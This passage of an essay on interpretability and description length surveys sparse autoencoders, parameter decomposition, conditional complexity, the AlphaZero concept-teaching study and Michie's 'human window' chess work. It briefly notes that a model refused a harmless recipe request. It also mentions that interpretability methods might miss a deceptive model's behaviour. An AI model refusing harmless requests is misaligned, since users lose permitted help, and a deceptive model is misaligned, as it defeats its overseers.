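In another of their cases, the shorter code has more active features. Every bird is an animal, so an ordinary autoencoder would learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which are never active together. A code can instead record whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. This always takes fewer bits, although a bird now activates two features instead of one.

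### Features that people can read one at a time

Neither sparsity nor description length requires that a person be able to make sense of one feature without the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues add this as a separate condition, which they call *independent additivity*. If z1, z2 and so on are the active features and e gives the explanation of whatever is in the brackets, then

e(z1 + z2 + ...) ≈ e(z1) + e(z2) + ...

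The paper's example is the phrase "the big blue bouncy ball", which a reader can understand by combining words learned separately. An ordinary autoencoder meets the condition because its decoder only adds features together, so each feature contributes the same direction to the activations regardless of which others are active.

Minimising bits would not produce this condition, and often works against it. When 8% of tokens are both French and about cooking, reporting the two features separately takes 938 bits per 1,000 tokens. A code with one codeword for each of the four combinations needs only about 680, because it uses the correlation between the features. A reader can easily learn four combinations, but with 25,000 features, a code that used every correlation would have codewords for huge numbers of combinations, and the reader could not tell what any one feature contributed to them.

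A decoder that did something more complicated than adding might shorten the description even more. The decoder itself would add little to the total length, because the sender transmits it only once. With a complicated enough decoder, the result would be something like the zip file.

Independent additivity requires more bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept the extra length by defining the length of a description as the sum of the lengths for its features. They still allow small trees of features, such as animal and bird, because a person can learn a whole tree as one unit.

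The condition concerns how features add up to activations, which is only part of what a reader needs to know. The network's next layer does more than add, so the effect of one feature on the output can depend on which other features are present. The condition also does not ensure that the reader has a concept to match any given feature.

### Splitting the weights

An autoencoder describes the results of a network's calculations but not how the weights produce them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) therefore decompose the weights. They assume that a network does not need all its mechanisms for every input. For example, deleting a mechanism that stores the knowledge that the sky is blue should not change the network's output on an input about something else.

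Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the whole list of weights as a sum of *components*, each of which is a list of the same length. Training pushes the components to add up to the original weights, and to do so in such a way that only a few are necessary for any one input. It also pushes each component to be simple, which Braun and colleagues measure by its *rank*. A rank-one matrix responds to one pattern in its input and produces one pattern in its output, so two lists of numbers describe it completely. A matrix of higher rank needs several such pairs. For an input x, they would like to minimise

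Σc sc(x) Σl rank(Pc,l)

where sc(x) is 1 if component c is active on that input and 0 if it is not, and Pc,l is the component's matrix in layer l. This stands in for the length of a description of the mechanisms at work on x. In practice they use a smooth substitute for rank, because training works by small adjustments and rank changes in jumps.

At each training step, the method estimates how much each component influences the output, runs the network again with only the most influential ones, and adjusts them so that the output matches the original.

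Braun and colleagues tried this on three kinds of toy network whose mechanisms they already knew. One kind compresses its inputs into fewer units and then restores them. In a version with 40 inputs and 10 units, the method recovered the 40 mechanisms with almost exactly the right directions (an average similarity of 0.996, where 1 is perfect) but made them 6% to 7% too small. Another network calculates 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. The method found a component for each function. When the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers, the method still found a component for each function, but more of the components partly served a second one. The method needed a lot of tuning, and every component took up as much memory as the whole network, which ruled out larger models.

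In these cases, searching for the shortest description led to the one the researchers already understood. This supports the link between compression and comprehension, but only for networks that researchers chose because their mechanisms were easy to state. Braun and colleagues did not test whether readers could follow the descriptions. They consider it an advantage that their method does not rely on human interpretability, because defining features as things people can interpret would exclude concepts that people do not have yet.

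Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the approach cheaper by building it from rank-one pieces, each within a single matrix. They also changed the way of deciding which pieces an input needs. A small extra network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input, and training then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays whole. A piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount, or vanish, and the output should stay the same regardless. A penalty pushes all the importances towards 0, so a piece should keep a high value only if the output depends on it. This version recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones where the first method struggled. The researchers left open how to group pieces that belong to the same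 mechanism, because in the toy networks the groups were obvious.

### A small language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended this method to a language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They first explain why components that add up to the network's weights can still be worthless. Someone could invent a separate component for every training input, tailored to give the right output, and then add one more so that they all sum to the weights. Each input would need only one component, but the result would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works.

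The lookup table fails if the output also has to stay the same when any mixture of the unneeded components is present, because those components interfere with each other. Random sampling can miss the mixtures that change the output most, so the new method also uses an optimiser to search for them. It then trains the components so that the output stays the same under those mixtures.

The model has four layers and 67 million weights, of which 28 million are in the matrices that the researchers decomposed. The method used about 10,000 rank-one pieces, and on average 205 of them matter for a given token. Listing those 205 takes about 2,700 bits if the receiver already has the full set. But each piece consists of between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so the full set contains 15 to 38 million numbers, about as many as the weights it replaces. The method therefore gives a much shorter description of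 what happens on one token without much shortening the description of the whole network.

Allowing more pieces did not make them split. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the maximum number of pieces eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the 10,000 figure). They also trained *transcoders*, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that predict a layer's output from its input. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The stable number of pieces is good evidence that it reflects something about the network rather than the researchers' settings.

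The evidence that the pieces are faithful is weaker. With only the pieces that count as important, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training, depending on the cutoff. The pieces withstand a 20-step search for harmful mixtures fairly well, but a 320-step search finds mixtures that completely change the output while altering only pieces that supposedly don't matter. The researchers think demanding complete resistance would be too strict, because an optimiser can always add up tiny amounts of noise from unused pieces, but they do not know how much resistance is enough.

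To check whether the pieces are interpretable, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several texts on which a piece was active and one on which it was not, and asked the model to pick the odd one out. Once the researchers ignored weak activity, the pieces scored about as well as features from ordinary transcoders. A good score means that a piece goes with a recognisable kind of text, but not that a person can follow how 205 pieces together produce the next word. The researchers report no trial with people.

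The researchers did use the description to change the model. They found pieces that are active mainly at the start of emoticons such as :) and rewrote the output of one so that the model would finish emoticons as a surprised face, :o. This worked, with some side effects. Conventional retraining on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and the side effects, and the researchers admit that they picked a favourable case. Still, they correctly predicted what a change to the weights would do.

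For grouping pieces into larger components, Bushnaq and colleagues use an explicit description length:

Σi si(log2 k + α ri)

Here k is the number of groups, si is how often group i matters, and ri is the number of rank-one pieces in it. The term log2 k is the length of the message needed to name the group to a receiver who already has the full list. The term α ri is the length of the message needed to send the group's contents to a receiver who has only this one input to explain. The researchers justify both terms by assuming that explanations should be easier for readers to generalise if the same groups recur on many inputs, and that each input should be easier to understand if there is less to inspect on it.

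The number α sets the relative weight of these two benefits, and counting bits cannot determine its value. With 10,000 groups and α at 20, the formula would merge two equally common pieces that occur together 90% of the time, but not two that occur together half the time. With α at 5, it would merge both pairs. The researchers did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because they found single pieces clear enough.

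Bushnaq and colleagues also say that they may be shortening the wrong description. They want a short account of the calculation that the network performs on an input, but they shorten a description of the weights it uses. This is only a proxy, because a few simple pieces can interact in complicated ways at the neurons. They have no general measure of how simple a calculation is, and call finding one an open problem.

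### Descriptions whose parts have no meaning yet

Both kinds of method produce lists of numbers, and researchers still have to work out what each list stands for. *Sparsify: A Mechanistic Interpretability Research Agenda* (Sharkey, 2024) treats this as a separate step. A *mathematical description* breaks the network into unlabelled parts, which a *semantic description* then labels with their meanings. Researchers check these meanings by using them to predict what the network will do.

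In the comments on the agenda, a reader questioned its claim that training an autoencoder for sparsity shortens the mathematical description. With enough features, only one has to be active at a time, which is as sparse as possible but unhelpful. An autoencoder is also longer than a plain list of neurons as a description of the network alone. A defender of the agenda replied that the description should cover the network together with its data, including which parts are active on which inputs. That description grows as fast as the data if each input has its own feature, but more slowly if new inputs mostly combine familiar parts.

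The defender also withdrew the word "explanation", arguing that an explanation involves understanding and so needs a semantic description as well as a mathematical one. By that standard, 1,405 bits per token is the length of a description, not of an explanation. Ayonrinde and colleagues, who include Sharkey, call the features explanations but add in a footnote that, strictly speaking, someone would still have to interpret them.

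The reader accepted the distinction but still doubted that "short" had a clear meaning. The length depends on what counts as a part, when a part counts as active and what kinds of compression are allowed. If any computer program counts as a description, autoencoders probably cannot provide the shortest one, just as any readable account of the modulo-113 network's exact weights is longer than its training recipe. Another participant proposed formal proof as the definition, which is the idea behind the compact proofs.

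Researchers chose to describe networks using features that add up and rank-one pieces before they minimised anything, and the shortest description would have been different with other kinds of parts. So when one of these methods produces parts that people understand, that is partly because of the format the researchers chose.

### A minimal description can still be enormous

Even the shortest description in a suitable format may be too long to read. Another commenter on Sharkey's agenda argued that a full explanation of a network probably can't be much shorter than the network itself. For a 10-terabyte model, the explanation would be as long as 10 million copies of *Moby-Dick*. The commenter allowed that human concepts might shorten it by a factor of 100. That would still leave the equivalent of 100,000 copies, which would take about 274 years to read at one copy a day.

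Another language model wrote a label of about eight words for each of the small language model's 10,000 pieces. Together the labels are about as long as a novel, and they leave out how the pieces interact.

The agenda's defender agreed that the manual could be that long, and suggested that AI systems could do most of the reading. How much of it people need would also depend on the purpose. Methods that have to keep working while a network is still in training might require understanding nearly all of the network. Checking a model for deception might require understanding only the relevant mechanisms, perhaps 0.0001% of the network. That would be ten of the 10 million books, but someone would first have to identify them.

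## The concepts a description takes for granted

An eight-word label for a piece of a language model is useful only to someone who understands those words. The label's length does not include what the reader had to learn beforehand, just as the length of a message does not include the decoder. The same description can therefore be short for one reader and need a long introduction for another who knows different things.

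### The invariance theorem

Changing the programming language changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of its shortest program) only by a limited amount, which seems to make the choice of decoder unimportant. If KA(x) and KB(x) are the complexities of x in two general-purpose languages, A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|KA(x) − KB(x)| ≤ c

This is the *invariance theorem*. Its proof uses an interpreter for B written in A, that is, a program in A that reads and runs programs written in B. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x, so KA(x) is at most KB(x) plus the length of the interpreter. An interpreter for A written in B gives the opposite bound, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

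An interpreter of a million bits adds almost nothing to a 1.6-trillion-bit list of weights, but it is more than 100 times as long as the five-frequency account of the modulo-113 network. If switching languages changes a description's length by at most c bits, and x is shorter than y by more than 2c bits in one language, then x is also shorter in the other. If the gap is smaller, the order can reverse.

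The constant can also be arbitrarily large. For example, someone could design a language in which the one-bit program 0 prints all the weights of the modulo-113 network, and in any program that begins with 1, the rest is run as Python. In this language the network has a one-bit description, and a Python program for anything else becomes one bit longer. The theorem still holds, because an interpreter for this language has to contain an exact description of the weights, such as the training recipe.

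When the decoder is a person, the interpreter is more like a course of study. The five-frequency account of the modulo-113 network takes about 8,000 bits for a reader who knows sines and cosines. Other readers would first need something like a textbook chapter, and 20 pages of 2,000 characters each come to 320,000 bits, 40 times the length of the account. The table of all the network's answers takes 87,000 bits and requires no trigonometry, so the account is shorter only for readers who already know the trigonometry. Nobody can calculate the constant for a real person, because that would mean writing down everything the person knows. A person also has far too little time and memory to act as a general-purpose computer.

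### Counting only what the reader lacks

A formula can include the reader's knowledge instead of ignoring it. The *conditional description length* K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x on a computer that already has y. Apart from a small overhead for marking where one part ends,

K(x) ≤ K(y) + K(x | y)

This has the same form as a two-part code, with y as the model and x as the data. If y is the trigonometry chapter and x is the five-frequency account, a reader who knows trigonometry needs only the second term, which is 8,000 bits long.

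However, K(x | y) depends on what a computer could work out from y, which may be much more than a person who has y can understand. If y is the list of the network's weights, the five frequencies have a very short conditional description, because a few lines of code can find them in the weights. But the researchers who discovered the frequencies had all the weights from the start and still needed a research project to find out what to look for. The formula is relevant to comprehension only if y consists of concepts the reader can use, not just information the reader has.

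Readers also differ in what they want to know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation depends on the reader's purpose as well as the reader's concepts. *Explanation for Whom?* gives the example of a developer and a regulator who carefully read the same plot of a model's behaviour and still disagree about whether it explains anything. Conditional description length can account for what each of them already knows, but not for what they want to find out.

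### Representation cost and interpretation cost

Gauderis and colleagues account for the reader by summing two description lengths. They start from a network decomposed into parts connected by wires. The *representation cost* is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and what each part does. The *interpretation cost* is the number of bits needed to describe how the parts' behaviour translates into terms a person understands. The sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation, because there may be a shorter way to convey the same thing.

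The rule that a shorter decomposition has to save at least as much as it adds in interpretation cost is their *parsimony criterion*:

fall in representation cost ≥ rise in interpretation cost

For example, suppose a method shortens a representation from 1,000 bits to 700, but the new parts are unfamiliar, so interpreting them takes 600 bits instead of the 200 needed for the old parts. The total rises from 1,200 bits to 1,300, so the compressed version is worse. It would have been better if interpreting the new parts had taken fewer than 500 bits.

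Gauderis and colleagues give the example of a small network that recognises two animals and two colours from 64 input features. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire in the diagram. Drawn as a single box, the network takes 2,096 bits to describe. A version with three connected boxes takes 1,824, but the box that decides the colour also receives a signal from the one that processes the animal. Removing that connection reduces the total to 1,744 bits.

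They add that this last step does not raise the interpretation cost, because it separates colour from animal. That is plausible, but they did not measure it. The step saves only 80 bits, or ten characters of text at 8 bits each, so using two more short words to explain the new parts would cancel the saving.

The margin is too generous in large networks instead. Removing half a million 16-bit weights from a decomposition saves 8 million bits. By the criterion, that would justify an extra million characters of explanation, about the length of two novels. The sum counts a bit that a computer stores and a bit that a person must learn equally. This makes sense for sending messages, but nobody has shown that it reflects a reader's effort.

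### A guarantee and its condition

The designer of a code can choose which decompositions get short codewords. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always passes the parsimony criterion if the code ranks decompositions by human difficulty, so that one with a lower representation cost is never harder to interpret. Without this condition, compression can fail the criterion. With it, lowering the representation cost never raises the interpretation cost, and the criterion holds because it compares the saving in the first with the rise in the second.

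In the example of 1,000 and 700 bits, such a code would have to give the decomposition that is harder to interpret more than 1,000 bits instead of 700. To design the code, someone would already have to know which decomposition people find harder, which is what researchers hoped to learn from the bit count.

Gauderis and colleagues reply that none of their proofs assume that networks are understandable. The code only makes compressibility depend on interpretability. If a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, no shorter decomposition will exist, and we will see this from the failure to compress. They suggest that sceptical readers treat the code as expressing a hope, rather than a belief, that networks are understandable. If that hope is mistaken, the code wastes some bits but still works as a code.

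This reply deals with the assumption about networks but not the one about readers. If the code ranks decompositions differently from how readers would, compression can succeed and still leave readers worse off, and the bit count will not show this. A failure to compress is also hard to establish, because the search may have missed a shorter description. Gauderis and colleagues mention that the code in their animal-and-colour example does not meet the condition, so the guarantee does not cover that example.

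They also make a weaker but more useful claim, that compression will help more reliably the closer a code comes to the real order of difficulty. They recommend codes that favour sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical decompositions, because they expect people to find these easier. Researchers could test such a code by having readers use pairs of decompositions and checking whether the one with the shorter code is usually easier. This would not require measuring difficulty in bits.

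Gauderis and colleagues do not report a test of this kind. They call interpretation cost "less explored" than representation cost, which understates the gap. The penalties used to train sparse autoencoders and parameter decompositions are all representation costs, and the values of 200 and 600 bits above are invented because hardly any real ones exist.

### Explanatory optimism

A suitable code is of little use if people cannot grasp the concepts inside a network at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such concepts *alien concepts* and distinguish them from unfamiliar ones, which a person could learn with some effort or a good explanation. In the strong version of their conjecture of *explanatory optimism*, people can understand everything that is important for the behaviour of an intelligent system, and in the weak version they can understand most of it. Both versions apply only to systems within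 some "explanatory complexity class", a term that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for later work to define.

They argue that interpretability research needs at least the weak version to be true, but say they do not argue that either version is. They suggest that, just as any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, perhaps any mind of a certain class can understand any other in that class, given enough time, notes and concise explanations.

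Like the proof of the invariance theorem, the analogy relies on the fact that an interpreter always exists, and it has the same weakness, since the interpreter can be any length. Strong explanatory optimism could therefore be true even if the necessary course of study took a thousand years. Simulating a network also doesn't require understanding it, since a clerk with enough paper could work through its multiplications without learning anything about how it solves its task.

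Chess provides better evidence. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and nothing in its training rewarded playing like a person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could still predict many human chess concepts accurately from the network's activations. Some concepts therefore seem to be useful to any strong player, human or not. But the researchers could test only for concepts that people already had, so their result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge lies outside those concepts.

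Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found less overlap in the deeper layers of another network, which has 270 million weights and plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations", but these may not be alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. The deeper layers have to produce a move, and they may just drop information that is no longer needed. Even if they contain unfamiliar concepts, the only way to find out whether people can learn those concepts is to try to teach them.

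### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with four of the world's best chess players. They first had to find concepts that people did not have. Before AlphaZero moves, it looks ahead along many possible lines of play. Schut and colleagues compared its activations z+ along the line it chose with its activations z− along a line it rejected. They then looked for a list of numbers v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that at every step

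v · z+ ≥ v · z−

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which measures how strongly v is present in the activations. The chosen line therefore has at least as much of each v as the rejected one. They also reversed the inequality to search for concepts that AlphaZero's plans avoid.

Many of the candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet have it (one that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept). This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because activations from AlphaZero's games did not consistently reproduce those concepts better than activations from human games did.

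The four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, each studied three or four of the surviving concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a name or a description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

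| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined accuracy rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. But given how many scores rose and fell, the usual calculation across the 13 concepts would give a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

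In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then withdrew it to e3. The pawn move slightly exposes Black's king, which allows White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. White stands better after the sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, but is lost if it isn't. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues say it is not clear exactly what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept. They describe the concept in words, but warn that the description may not fully capture it.

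The lesson took only about 1,150 bits. It consisted of four worked examples, each with a position and ten moves. A position takes at most 237 bits, since each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, and ten moves at about 5 bits each add another 50. This was enough for some of the concepts because the learners were grandmasters. Someone who did not know the rules would learn nothing from the same bits, so the description is short only given what the reader already knows.

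The main weakness of the study with grandmasters is that it has no control group. When Schut and colleagues taught the earlier versions of AlphaZero, they found that lessons about a concept worked better than lessons made from random positions. The grandmasters, who had no such comparison, may have improved because they had learned to expect surprising moves, or because the later puzzles were easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they think elite players look for surprising moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

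The result is encouraging but narrow evidence for explanatory optimism. It suggests that some concepts missing from people's vocabulary are unfamiliar rather than alien, since people can learn them. It does not show this for most concepts, because the researchers selected the ones that were easiest to teach to another network. The grandmasters also learned to choose AlphaZero's moves, not to follow a description of its network, and nobody tested whether the lessons would have made such a description easier for them to follow.

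### New words

The grandmasters' new concepts have no names, so a player who wanted to use one in an explanation would have to show the puzzles again. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for the concepts that machines use. They consider the objection that existing words are enough, because a longer description can express any new idea. They accept that such a description may exist, but point out that without a word for "house", people would have to describe one every time. A word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

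A successful word is general enough to be used often and specific enough to be informative. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would hardly ever be useful, while a word as general as "thing" conveys very little. Similarly, among the dictionaries for a sparse autoencoder, the one that gave the shortest code had features larger than tiny fragments but smaller than whole digits.

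They also think new words protect against wishful thinking. If researchers label a neuron "sentiment", readers will assume that it responds to what they themselves mean by sentiment. An invented word would remind them that the match is only partial, but it means nothing to them at first. The familiar label seems easy to interpret, though some of what readers take from it may be false, as when misleading variable names led programming students to quick wrong answers.

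Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. They added new words to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents each word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One of the words stood for the human idea of variety in answers. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 without the new word, the model mostly guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Random guessing would reach 69% after ten guesses. With the new word in the request, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

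That experiment taught a human concept to a machine. To give people a word for one of the machine's concepts, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on answers that Gemma itself had rated as good or bad. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good in this sense, Gemma refused to give one. The word clearly refers to something in the model, but a person who uses it still has to work out what. Hewitt and colleagues say that referring to a concept does not mean understanding it, and they did not test whether people could learn the word's meaning.

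### Spreading the cost of a lesson

The argument about "house" can be put in bits. Suppose describing a concept in full takes d bits each time, a word for it takes w bits, and teaching someone the word takes T bits once. After n uses, the word has saved bits overall if

n > T / (d − w)

For example, suppose the full description is 300 characters long, or 2,400 bits, and the word is five characters, or 40 bits. If teaching the word takes ten times as many bits as one description, because the learner needs examples, then T is 24,000 bits, and the total saved by using the word first exceeds T at the eleventh use.

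The same reasoning changes the verdict on the decomposition that failed the parsimony criterion. Its parts took 400 more bits to interpret, but a reader has to learn them only once. If other networks contain the same parts, the decomposition saves 300 bits on each of those networks too.

| Networks the reader studies | Total with the original parts | Total with the new parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 bits | 1,300 bits |
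| 2 | 2,200 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 10 | 10,200 bits | 7,600 bits |

A decomposition can therefore be a good choice for someone who will study many networks even if it is a bad one for someone who wants to understand only one. Modular addition is a favourable case because a reader who has learned how one network places numbers on circles can follow another that uses the same method after learning little more than its frequencies.

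A description can take a concept for granted only if the concept means the same thing wherever it occurs, as independent additivity requires of features within a single network. The concept also has to recur across models, or the reader will have to learn a new vocabulary for each one.

The number of concepts a reader must learn matters too. Suppose a reader needed four worked examples for each of the roughly 10,000 pieces of the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and spent one minute on each example. Studying them all would take 667 hours, or about four months full-time. The reader could sensibly start with the pieces that matter most often, but someone checking the model for dangerous behaviour might need to know the rare ones.

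The model could do some of the teaching itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes that people learn what models know by interacting with them, and regards this as particularly useful for teaching people superhuman knowledge. The paper acknowledges that the approach may be incomplete and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model. It suggests that methods that inspect the model directly may be more suitable for high-stakes safety work.

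## The steps a reader must carry out

A reader who knows every concept in a description may still be unable to use it, because getting an answer from it takes too many steps or too much memory. This can happen even when the description is short. For example, nobody could finish carrying out the recipe for training the modulo-113 network with pencil and paper.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, studied this problem in the 1970s and 1980s using chess endgames, in which only a few pieces are left. Computers could solve these endgames completely, but strong players still found them difficult.

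### An endgame in four million entries

In the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook, the side with the queen can nearly always force a win. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Labs calculated the best play for both sides in each of about 4 million positions and stored the results in a table. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino quote Michie's account of a 1977 demonstration in Toronto. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the side with the queen against the table's defence. They tried many times and could not win. They then wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, but Thompson could not tell them, and the table contained only positions and moves.

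A much shorter description consists of the rules of chess and an instruction to search. A computer following it tries every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, assuming that what is good for one player is bad for the other. Van Emden and Vellino estimate that such a program takes around 10,000 bytes, or 80,000 bits. An entry in Thompson's table needs about 5 bits, because a queen and king have at most 35 moves between them. The whole table therefore takes about 20 million bits, or 250 times as many as the program.

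Anyone who knows chess can check the short program, so it is what Michie calls human-intelligible. It is not human-executable, because with ten possible moves at each turn, looking 12 turns ahead means following a trillion lines of play, which nobody can do mentally. The table is human-executable. If someone printed it in order like a telephone directory, a person could find any entry in about 22 steps by repeatedly opening the remaining pages in the middle and discarding the half without the entry. But the table is not human-intelligible, because the entry would give no reason for the move, which might look wrong even to a master.

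### The human window

A chess expert can shorten the search by dividing the endgame into stages. For example, White might first aim to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. Each search then has to reach only the next goal rather than checkmate. If three stages of four turns each replace one search of 12 turns, there are 10,000 lines of play per stage and 30,000 in total, instead of a trillion. The description becomes longer because it has to include the goals and when each applies, but following it takes far fewer steps.

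A programmer can shorten the table by grouping the positions that have the same best move and replacing each group with a rule about what its positions have in common. The user then has to check a position's features instead of looking the position up.

Michie called the range of descriptions that people can both understand and carry out the *human window*. Van Emden and Vellino place both compromises inside it. They add that a division into very many small stages would fall outside it, because people could not keep track of them. This is their own judgement, and they do not report that any player tried to use either kind of program. Even 30,000 lines are far too many for a person to follow one by one, so the stages would have to be much easier than in the example.

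Van Emden and Vellino also argue that the same compromises suit computers. Storing more results speeds up a search, and using more computation makes a table smaller, but both have diminishing returns. The cheapest machine that can do the job should therefore have moderate memory and speed, which would suit a program built from stages or rules. If so, saving money would tend to produce programs with concepts in them. But the argument relies on sketched curves, not measurements, and they concede that even the cheapest computers on sale can store the whole table for this endgame. Saving money also doesn't ensure that the concepts are ones people have.

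Michie wanted programs inside the human window so that people could supervise them. He often cited Hoogovens, a Dutch steelworks that put a rolling mill under computer control in the 1970s. The operators could override the computer but could not understand what it was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working well, and after they learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they should have. Productivity fell below that of plants with traditional controls, as Shapiro (1983) notes in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*.

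### Decision trees that experts could not follow

A *decision tree* is a set of questions in which each answer leads to another question or a verdict. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ross Quinlan wrote ID3, a program that builds decision trees from examples. Gaines's *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs* quotes Quinlan's account of a tree that ID3 built for a chess endgame. The tree was correct for every position and efficient to run, but Michie reported that chess experts could make nothing of it and called it "a total blackout".

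Don Beal's program for the ending with a king and pawn against a lone king was a table of just 48 rules. It correctly separated wins from draws and ran exceptionally fast, but Shapiro describes it as completely opaque to human inspection. A description can therefore be short and need little computation but still be outside the human window.

Shapiro, who worked with Michie in Edinburgh, wanted decision trees that were "brain-compatible", meaning a person could understand them and apply them mentally to any position. He tested the idea mainly on a chess ending in which White has a pawn one step from becoming a queen and Black has a rook. There are 209,718 legal positions with White to move, and White wins 129,825 of them. Chess players helped divide the problem into smaller questions, such as whether Black can delay the pawn. An interactive version of ID3 then used examples from the players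 to build a tree of at most seven tests for each question.

The resulting nine trees had 108 nodes (questions and verdicts) in total and, after some final corrections, gave the right answer for every position. Shapiro also had ID3 build 50 single trees from the same basic tests, without dividing the problem. These were correct too. They had 95.6 nodes on average and used 15.5% fewer computing resources, counting both time and memory. The readable description was therefore about 13% longer than the opaque ones.

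No readers compared the two kinds of tree, so the judgment about readability is Shapiro's own. It is plausible, because someone using the nine trees works through only a few tests at a time, and each tree ends in an answer with a name and a meaning in chess. With a single large tree, they would get no meaningful answer until the end.

The players' division into smaller questions also helped the computer learn. ID3 needed 61 example positions to build the nine trees. Single trees built from the same 61 examples were right for only 72% of positions on average, and in one experiment a fully correct single tree needed 175 examples.

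After four weeks of work the rules were still wrong in 1,918 positions, less than 1% of the total, and finding and correcting most of these errors took another six weeks. In the simpler ending with a lone pawn, removing two tests for special cases reduced one tree from 17 nodes to 13 and left it 99.998% accurate. Shapiro suggested leaving such cases out of a rule to keep it within the human window, and handling them by other means. This resembles a two-part code, except that the choice of which cases to treat as exceptions depends on what a reader can manage instead of on what saves the most bits.

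Gaines built exceptions into the rules. In a rook-against-knight ending with 647 cases, the default verdict is "safe", which is right for 613 of them, and one set of conditions identifies the 34 losses. Another version uses exceptions to exceptions. It also starts from "safe", but a first exception changes the verdict to "lost", an exception to that changes it back to "safe", and a further exception changes it to "lost" again. The last exception covers only four cases, but the reader has to keep track of three reversals to reach it.

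Gaines argues that graphs of such rules are easier to understand than trees because they are smaller. Using the tests defined in Shapiro's project, a computer produced a graph for the pawn-and-rook ending that was about as simple as the experts' solution, without relying on their division of the problem into questions. This is evidence that a better format can shorten a description a great deal. The claim that the result is also easier to follow is again the author's judgement.

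### Measures that charge for time

Kolmogorov complexity takes no account of how long the shortest program runs. Charles Bennett's *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988) introduced a measure that does. In its simplest form, the *logical depth* of an object x is the shortest time in which any program of nearly minimal length can produce it:

depth(x) = the smallest t(p) among programs p that produce x and have length at most K(x) + s

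Here t(p) is the number of steps that p takes, K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and s is the number of extra bits allowed. A string of coin tosses has low depth, because its shortest program just prints it. So does 0001 repeated 2,500 times. Thompson's table is probably deep, because the short program that produces it has to do an enormous search and the obvious fast program contains the whole table. But there may be a short, fast program that nobody has found.

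Bennett's example was an almanac that gives the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. It contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating. Depth thus gives a reason to send a longer description than necessary, because the longer one contains work already done. That work need not be intelligible, though. Someone who looks up a move in Thompson's table avoids all the searching but does not learn why the move is good.

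The computer scientist Leonid Levin combined length and time in one number. *Levin's cost* of an object is

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log2 t(p)

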